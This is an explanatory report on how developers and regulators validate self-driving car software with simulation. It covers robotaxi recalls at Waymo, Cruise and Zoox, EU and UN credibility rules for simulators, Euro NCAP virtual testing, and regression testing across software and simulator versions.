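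Under the 3/*n* rule, testers who want to show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 road closures must test it on about 3,000 different closures without it entering any. A track crew could stage a few dozen. Simulation can supply the rest if simulated cones, signs and headlights look the same to the software as real ones, and if the layouts vary as widely as those road crews set up.

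The number of events on the road cannot show whether the June remedy helped. There were 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, which suggests little change. But the fleet had grown, Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and nobody outside the company knows how many closures the cars handled correctly. The 11 autumn events would be a failure rate of 5.5% if the cars met 200 closures in that period, and 0.1% if they met 10,000.

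### Cruise and Zoox

The most serious case involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise recalled 950 cars that November. It said the collision-detection software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car was designed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact. The new software would keep the car where it was after a similar crash. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar event with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

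At that rate, a fleet would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering the problem at least once. Only a deliberately designed test could have found it before release, and someone would have had to think of testing what the car does *after* a collision. Most of the collision tests described so far stop at the impact. The remedy was never tested much on the road either, because Cruise had already stopped driverless operation, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024.

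Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025 after a crash in Las Vegas. An empty Zoox robotaxi wrongly predicted the movement of a car approaching from the side, then braked but could not avoid contact. Zoox paused driverless driving, said that analysis and testing had identified the cause, and updated the software before resuming.

Later that month Zoox issued another recall, after an electric-scooter rider ran into a robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started moving again but did not touch the rider a second time. The fault differed from the one in Las Vegas but closely resembled Cruise's. Cruise's crash had made the danger widely known 19 months earlier, but a recall at one company doesn't automatically lead another to add the scenario to its tests.

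### Sorting the causes

Testing could miss such faults in four ways. The test suite may not include the scenario. It may include the scenario but simulate sensors or road users unrealistically. The software may make the same mistake in simulation and still meet the pass criterion. Or the fault may depend on something that no practical test before release could have exposed.

A developer can often tell these apart by rebuilding the event and running the software version that was in the car:

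1. If the simulated car repeats the mistake and fails the test, the simulator was good enough and the scenario was missing.
2. If it repeats the mistake and passes, the criterion was wrong.
3. If it behaves correctly in many repeated runs, the simulated sensors, road users or vehicle probably differ from the real ones in some way that matters.

Waymo, Cruise and Zoox have the recordings to do this, but the public evidence does not include the results. For most of the cases, it rules out very little:

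| Case | What is known about the fault | Explanations that remain plausible |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | New predictions set off an old rule about blocking priority vehicles | Missing scenario, unrealistic simulated bus, wrong criterion |
| School buses after the correction | Causes under investigation | Any |
| Freeway construction, spring 2026 | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both | Missing scenario, unrealistic signs and cones, wrong criterion |
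| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Cars failed to recognise or avoid closed lanes | Any |
| Flooded roads | Car detected the water and slowed but might not stop | Missing scenario, wrong criterion |
| Chains and gates | Car hit them | Missing scenario, unrealistic simulated sensors |
| Hand signals | Officer became hidden after giving directions | Missing scenario, unrealistic simulated officer |
| Cruise | Software mistook the type of crash | Missing scenario, unrealistic simulated impact |
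| Zoox, Las Vegas | Software wrongly predicted another car's movement | Missing scenario, unrealistic simulated driver |

The flood case comes closest to ruling out one possible cause, an inaccurate model of how water looks to a lidar. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car could slow without stopping in response to detecting the water. The real car had therefore found the water and then made the wrong decision, so the fault could be explained without an inaccurate lidar model.

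In the original school-bus case, the three remaining explanations are all plausible. The test suite might have contained many stopped buses but none that stayed long enough for the software to treat it as an obstruction. The simulated buses might have stood perfectly still, whereas small movements of a real bus made the new software predict that it was about to leave. Or the test might have ended as soon as the car stopped, recording a pass before the car drove off again. The fourth explanation is unlikely because Waymo's engineers found the cause within weeks and were satisfied that they could validate a correction.

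A collision-based criterion would also have passed every known school-bus event in the 2025 filing and every closed-lane event in 2026, since none ended in a crash. Waymo's release criteria include obeying the rules of the road, so it presumably had tests that could have caught these failures. It is also possible that reviewers saw a few such failures and judged them acceptable. Waymo's process allows this, but outsiders cannot tell whether it happened.

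### Crash rates as a check on release testing

Waymo responds to these cases by citing its crash record. When it agreed to the first school-bus recall, its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By autumn 2026, the company claimed 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers.

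The crash record and the recalls are compatible, because a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count. If one such entry in 1,000 ended in a serious crash, the 24 freeway events of 2026 would be expected to cause 0.024 serious crashes. The danger is real, but it is far too small to show up in the fleet's crash rate unless these events become much more common or one happens to cause a crash.

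An average over many releases can also hide a bad one. Suppose a faulty version raised the rate of serious crashes by half and stayed on the road for eight weeks, at 4 million miles a week. Those 32 million miles would be about 12% of the 270 million that Waymo had reported by September 2026, so the overall rate would rise by only about 6%. Looking at the eight weeks separately would not help much. If serious crashes normally happened once in 20 million miles, the expected number would be 1.6 without the fault and 2.4 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

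A single crash also doesn't necessarily mean that release testing failed. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation. Whether the crash reflects a failure of release testing depends on whether the car was driving carefully enough near a school at drop-off time, and whether it could still have stopped after the child appeared.

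More frequent events provide a faster check. Waymo found the school-bus fault because the rate of one specific violation had gone up, long before the fault could have affected any injury statistic. The decision to send out a correction came 38 days after the first known event. A developer that tracks the rate of such violations per bus or closure encountered, separately for each release, can detect a regression within weeks and compare the rates with what its simulations predicted for that release.

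Human drivers are not always the right standard for judging traffic violations by self-driving cars. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the 2025 recall, and still went ahead with it.

### Why recalls cannot give a failure rate for simulation

It is tempting to count the recalls and conclude that simulation misses some particular share of faults. That share would be:

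missed share = faults missed / (faults missed + faults caught)

Recalls include only some of the serious faults that testing missed and none of those it caught, so they can't be used to calculate the share it missed. The six Waymo recalls described here would mean that testing missed half of all serious faults if it had caught six others before release, but only 0.1% if it had caught 5,994. Waymo doesn't publish the number of serious faults it catches before release.

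The number of faults that testing missed is also uncertain. The situations that trigger some faults may never have occurred on the road. Other faults may have appeared but gone unreported, or the developer may have fixed them without considering them safety defects. A company that monitors its fleet closely will also find and recall more faults than a careless one with the same software. One recall filing can cover 13 events or a single collision, so the number of recalls depends partly on how a company groups its problems.

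A fault that reached the road had escaped any track tests and supervised driving as well as simulation, or someone had accepted it. The recall does not show which of these tests had a realistic chance of catching it. To estimate how often its simulator misses a fault, a developer would have to record, for every serious fault it knows of, including those caught before release, whether the simulator showed it when engineers first ran that version of the software.

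## What regulators and safety raters accept as evidence

Under the European Union's rules, the manufacturer must document the simulator's credibility, meaning the case that it is good enough for a stated use, and the authorities may check that case with physical tests. The rules do not require a record of which serious faults the simulator has revealed and which it has missed, although such a record would give a regulator direct evidence of the simulator's value.

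### The simulation handbook

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts a forum, known as WP.29, where governments agree on common vehicle rules. In June 2023, WP.29 adopted UNECE's *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines* (2023). These had no legal force, and the official who presented them described the work as pre-regulatory. The European Union had already put a credibility assessment of the same design into law in 2022. Its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which is on the legal website EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers that rely on simulation to produce a "simulation handbook":

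| Topic | What the manufacturer documents |
|---|---|
| Scope | What the simulator is for, its assumptions and known limits, and the scenarios that engineers used to validate it |
| Versions | The changes in each release, the internal review that accepted it, and which version produced each result |
| People | Why the teams that validate and use the simulator are competent |
| Data | The measurements behind the validation, their quality, and how engineers calibrated the models |
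| Verification | Checks for programming and numerical errors, and a list of the parameters that affect the results most |
| Validation | The measures, thresholds and scenarios for comparing simulation with reality |
| Uncertainty | How far errors in the inputs, parameters and assumptions could change a result |

Verification here means checking that the program solves its own equations correctly. A brake model with far too much tyre grip could pass verification, because only validation compares the model with a real car.

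The uncertainty analysis affects what counts as a pass. Suppose a car brakes from 20 m/s, and engineers know only that the brake delay is between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds and the deceleration between 6.5 and 7.5 m/s². The simulated car stops in 33.6 metres with the middle values and 36.8 metres with the worst. The regulation requires safety margins that reflect this kind of uncertainty, so the manufacturer might reject any simulated stop with less than 3.2 metres to spare. About two-thirds of that margin comes from the deceleration, so measuring the tyres' grip more precisely would shrink it more than measuring the brake delay more precisely.

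Manufacturers also have to measure how much the results of any model that uses randomness vary, and be able to repeat a run exactly. These requirements would expose many of the flaky tests that Amini and colleagues found.

The regulation requires manufacturers to document how they calibrated and validated their models, but it does not explicitly require separate data for the two. Its examples of validation measures include detection rates, speeds and the moment when braking starts. It does not require anyone to count how often the software passed a test in simulation but failed it on the track.

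The regulation requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulator to perform "in the same manner" in scenarios outside the validation scope. This requirement is probably impossible to meet, because no finite set of tests can guarantee that. A brake model that matches every stop from one speed can still be wrong at another. The regulation's other approach, defining an "envelope" within which the simulator may support the assessment, is much easier to defend.

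### Who checks it

In Europe, a national type-approval authority has to approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell it. The authority assesses the handbook and may run physical tests of the complete simulator, but the regulation does not require these tests. An authority could therefore accept a simulator based on the manufacturer's own comparisons. It is also not allowed to replace the manufacturer's judgement of the simulation team's competence with its own.

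The authority tests the car itself separately. In one test, a vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals an obstacle, which may be a stopped car, a motorcycle, a pedestrian, a blocked lane or several obstacles in a row. In its wider assessment, the manufacturer has to demonstrate safety in conditions that these tests leave out, and simulation can supply part of that evidence.

An authority could use the same track tests to check the simulator with little extra work. It would ask the manufacturer to submit simulated results before each test, then compare them with the track results. The manufacturer could not tune the simulator to match those results because it would not have them yet.

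After the system goes on sale, the manufacturer has to report each year on how it has performed and show that this is consistent with the safety performance assessed before launch. If simulation had predicted one emergency manoeuvre per 10,000 kilometres and the fleet recorded three, this comparison could reveal the error, but only after the vehicles were already on the road, and only for events that happen often enough to measure.

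Guidance on meeting the rules is now longer than the rules themselves. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has an appendix of technical guidance just on the credibility assessment. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) covers only one component of the simulator, and TechWorks expects similar documents for every other part. The approach has also spread from self-driving cars to driver-assistance systems, for which a UN regulation, also on EUR-Lex, has its own annex on simulator credibility.

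### The UN regulation in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems, in two versions with a shared technical core. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and EU members, and these countries recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation, which also covers the United States, China and Canada, is a template that each country must turn into its own rules.

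The binding version is not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185. It becomes law unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had given an expected start date about a month after the vote.

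According to UN News, manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that, under the draft global version of the rules, engineers must understand a simulator well enough to rely on its results and know its limits. Authorities judge whether the test environment is suitable and may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

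The rules contain few fixed pass marks. According to a session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods. This approach suits a technology whose failures are hard to list in advance, but it depends heavily on the assessor's skill.

A guidance document is supposed to help assessors apply the rules consistently. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that some governments wanted the guidance finished early, while others feared that a faster timetable would disrupt their national consultations. WP.29 may adopt the guidance in March 2027, so the regulation could take effect first.

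Two proposals from April 2026 concern the tests an assessor can demand. *ADS* (2026), from the engineering society SAE, would let the authority identify scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request more tests or variations on existing ones. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) covers confirmatory tests, in which the assessor chooses scenarios to check the manufacturer's claims. These tests could be virtual, as long as they stay within what the simulator can do.

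A virtual confirmatory test guards well against a manufacturer picking only easy scenarios, but not against an inaccurate simulator if the assessor uses the manufacturer's own. For example, if the simulated brakes are too strong, the same error will affect the assessor's new scenarios.

### Which updates need a new assessment

Software updates come under a separate law, UN Regulation No. 156, which requires the manufacturer to assess whether an update to cars already on the road affects their compliance with the rules. UNECE's *UN R156* (2026) proposes changes to the non-binding guidance on how to demonstrate this through documents, presentations and audits. The EU's approval certificate for an automated driving system also identifies the system's software and gives the number of a separate approval for software updates.

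The need for a new assessment therefore depends on an update's effect, not on how much code has changed. This rule is sensible, but the effect of retraining a neural network is hard to predict, as the ContinualDrive experiments showed. Manufacturers often have to run their regression tests to find out whether an update affects compliance, and the simulator's accuracy limits how far those tests can be trusted.

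An update that makes the car brake harder or rely on fainter lidar returns can take it outside the range in which the simulator has been validated, even if the car's approved driving conditions stay the same. The simulator then needs new comparisons with the real car.

### How national rules differ

The EU has the clearest requirement for simulator validation, and it has begun to loosen its limits on how many driverless vehicles manufacturers can register. Since 2022, a small-series scheme has allowed them to register up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step toward allowing unlimited numbers of self-parking cars. It caps their speed at 30 km/h and adds test scenarios, such as a small obstacle just beyond a ramp.

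The amendment makes the approval authority responsible for setting the pass and fail criteria for the new parking tests. It leaves the simulation handbook unchanged, and the manufacturer still chooses the simulator's tolerance and has to justify it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for authorising vehicles, licensing operators and monitoring cars in use, but the government still has to write much of the secondary legislation. The rules for simulators and updates will depend partly on that legislation. In *UN automated driving regulation* (2026), Ben Gardner of the law firm Shoosmiths expects Britain to align its technical requirements with the UN rules.

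China told a UNECE meeting in January 2026 that its national regulation was based on the draft global rules, with additional and more detailed provisions. If the regulation keeps the UN approach to test environments, Chinese developers will also have to justify their simulators. Companies that hope to reuse one safety case everywhere could find that the added provisions lead a Chinese authority to ask for evidence that a European one did not.

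As of May 2026, the US had no federal safety rule in force specifically for automated driving systems, according to Inside Global Tech. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they don't need federal approval for a simulator or a new software release. The main federal check comes after release, through investigations and recalls like those over school buses and closed lanes.

That could change if the United States adopts the global rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked the public whether the draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with existing US standards and how it would affect innovation. Countries that signed the agreement are expected to start incorporating some or all of the rules into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so only has to send WP.29 a written notice with its reasons. NHTSA's *Report to Congress* mentions that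 the agency is also studying how to verify and validate simulation models.

California can impose its own restrictions, as it did when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. A regulator with that power can act without first determining whether the simulator was accurate, but only after cars have driven badly in traffic.

### Euro NCAP's virtual tests

Euro NCAP has gone further than lawmakers in setting numerical limits for simulator accuracy. Its virtual-testing protocol specifies how much simulated results may differ from measured ones, and testers repeat some of the simulated cases on a track. Euro NCAP rates cars for buyers but does not approve them for sale, so a manufacturer with a poor simulator risks a lower star rating rather than a ban on sales.

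The value of spot checks depends on how testers choose them. Suppose a manufacturer submits 100 simulated results, 5 of which are wrong. Testers who repeat 10 at random have a 42% chance of finding at least one of the errors. They can improve their odds by choosing cases in which the simulated car barely stopped in time, where a small error is most likely to change the verdict. They must also keep their selection secret in advance, or the manufacturer could tune the simulator to those ten cases.

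The protocol also allows idealised perception, like the ideal sensors in Volvo's simulator, so a pass shows only that the car responds correctly once it has the pedestrian's position. A car whose camera loses track of pedestrians at dusk could pass every simulated case. The spot checks use real sensors, but they cover only the cases that testers repeat.

### Credible parts and a doubtful whole

Most guidance divides a simulator into components because different teams or suppliers build the brake, tyre and sensor models. In *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, engineers from the French research institute SystemX, Renault, Stellantis and other companies, question whether a simulator made of credible components is itself credible. Errors that are acceptable in each component can add up to an unacceptable total.

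For example, suppose a simulated car brakes from 20 m/s and each component has passed its own check:

| Component | Error | Effect on where the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar model | Detects the obstacle 3 m too early | 3 m |
| Brake delay | 0.1 s too short | 2 m |
| Tyre and brake force | Deceleration of 7.35 instead of 7 m/s² | 1.4 m |
| **Whole simulator** | | **6.4 m** |

A team that allowed 3 metres of error per component would approve all three, even though the simulated car would stop more than 6 metres short of where the real one does.

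Barbedienne and colleagues reviewed the EU regulation and four other frameworks for judging the credibility of simulation models. NASA's standard covers the whole life of a model, from the origin of its data to technical review. A maturity model by Oberkampf and colleagues grades features such as geometry, physics and validation. The industry association prostep ivip plots a model's strengths and weaknesses on a spider chart, and SystemX uses a questionnaire with minimum scores that rise with the risk.

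The critics mainly object that these five frameworks rely largely on what the model's builder declares and give others few ways to verify it. This is a serious weakness when a supplier delivers a model in a sealed format to protect its trade secrets. The criticism is more credible because it comes partly from SystemX, whose own questionnaire is one of the five frameworks.

They also write that all five frameworks assess single models and have no systematic way to deal with combinations. That is slightly unfair to the EU regulation, which covers the whole chain of simulation tools and lists validation of the integrated system as an option. But a manufacturer may choose "one or more" of four approaches, and can therefore validate the components separately instead.

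Barbedienne and colleagues suggest measuring how much each component affects the final result. One existing technique, the Morris method, starts from a random combination of settings and changes one parameter at a time. It repeats this from several starting points. With *p* parameters and *r* starting points, the number of simulations is:

*r* × (*p* + 1)

Testing 20 parameters from 10 starting points takes 210 simulations. A parameter with a large average effect, such as tyre grip, deserves careful measurement. If a parameter's effect varies widely between starting points, it probably interacts with something else. Brake delay, for instance, matters much more at high speed.

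The method ranks parameters rather than whole components, so it cannot directly show whether a supplier's sensor model is good enough. It also cannot reveal something that every component leaves out. If no model includes spray from lorries, for example, changing the existing parameters will not show that spray matters, so engineers still need paired tests of the complete car.

ISO has registered the final draft of an international standard for assessing virtual test environments as a whole, both open-loop and closed-loop. The standard does not cover the validation of individual sensor and vehicle models, so developers would have to check those separately.

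### Fixed tolerances or separate judgements

Regulators could set one tolerance for all developers, such as requiring simulated stopping distances to be within a metre of the real ones. Assessors could apply such a rule without being simulation experts, and buyers and authorities could use it to compare companies. A developer could not loosen the limit after a disappointing result.

Developers currently set their own limits on simulator error, for the most part. Fei and colleagues explain that the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires a manufacturer to show that its simulator correlates with physical tests in the domain where it will be used. On Volvo's scale, an error of 25% is "fair". Another company could call the same error "good", and an outsider reading only the labels would think that company's simulator was better than Volvo's.

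A single tolerance is a problem because the same error can be harmless in one test and change the result of another. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore argue for judging each claim separately, with evidence suited to it. In their review, they did not assume that using more physical parts made a comparison stronger evidence.

A drawback of judging every claim separately is that a company can argue that whatever error it found is acceptable, and the authority needs enough expertise to disagree.

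Regulators could avoid much of this conflict by fixing the rule rather than the number. As with the error ranges from conformal prediction, a simulated pass would count only if the car had more room to spare than the simulator's largest plausible error in similar conditions. Suppose software passes 1,000 simulated stops:

| Room to spare in simulation | Stops | Accepted if the error is up to 1 m | Accepted if the error is up to 3 m |
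|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 m | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 1 to 3 m | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Less than 1 m | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Left for the track** | | **30** | **100** |

The less accurate simulator can still be used for the easy cases, but its owner has to do more than three times as much track testing. This gives developers a reason to improve their simulators, and regulators don't have to guess the right tolerance for every scenario. The rule still depends on an honest estimate of the error, so the authority should choose some of the physical tests used to make that estimate.

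### When the simulator itself changes

Developers update their simulators as well as their driving software. The EU regulation requires them to describe the changes in each simulator release, record the review that accepted it and keep every version used to produce evidence for certification. They may reuse results from earlier credibility assessments, but the regulation does not specify which comparisons with physical tests they must repeat.

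Changing the simulator and the driving software together can hide a regression. Suppose a developer updates both and finds that failures in its 10,000 scenarios have fallen from 120 to 90. Running all four combinations gives a different picture:

| Failures | Old simulator | New simulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Old driving software** | 120 | 80 |
| **New driving software** | 130 | 90 |

The new driving software fails ten more times than the old software in either simulator, so the apparent improvement came entirely from the change of simulator. To compare releases fairly, engineers have to rerun the old software in the new simulator and compare the results scenario by scenario.

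The table does not show which simulator is more accurate. The new one may have removed 40 false alarms, or it may have given the simulated tyres too much grip and hidden 40 real failures. Engineers can check by rerunning past track tests in both simulators, using the driving software that was in the car at the time. If the old simulator reproduces 27 of 29 real failures and the new one only 23, the new one is more likely to pass unsafe software, however realistic its images look.

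How much to repeat depends on what has changed:

- After a change to the tyre or brake model, engineers need to repeat the braking and swerving comparisons, including those at the limit of grip.
- After a change to the rendering or a sensor model, they need to rerun the current detector on matched real and simulated data.
- After a change to the timing or the connections between components, they need to repeat complete closed-loop tests, because every component may be as accurate as before while the whole car reacts later.
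- After retraining a learned simulator, they need to repeat all of these, since the training may have altered any part of its behaviour. Under the levels that Oefinger and colleagues propose for world models, the new version would have to earn its level again.

Each of these changes also requires a new uncertainty estimate and a review of the envelope. A better tyre model might justify using the simulator for wet-road tests for the first time, but only after its results have been compared with those from real vehicles on wet roads.

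Stored track tests are no longer an independent check once engineers have used them to correct the simulator. The developer then needs new track recordings, chosen by people who did not build the new version. It also needs a working copy of the old simulator, which can be hard to get if a supplier runs the software on its own computers and does not keep the previous release.
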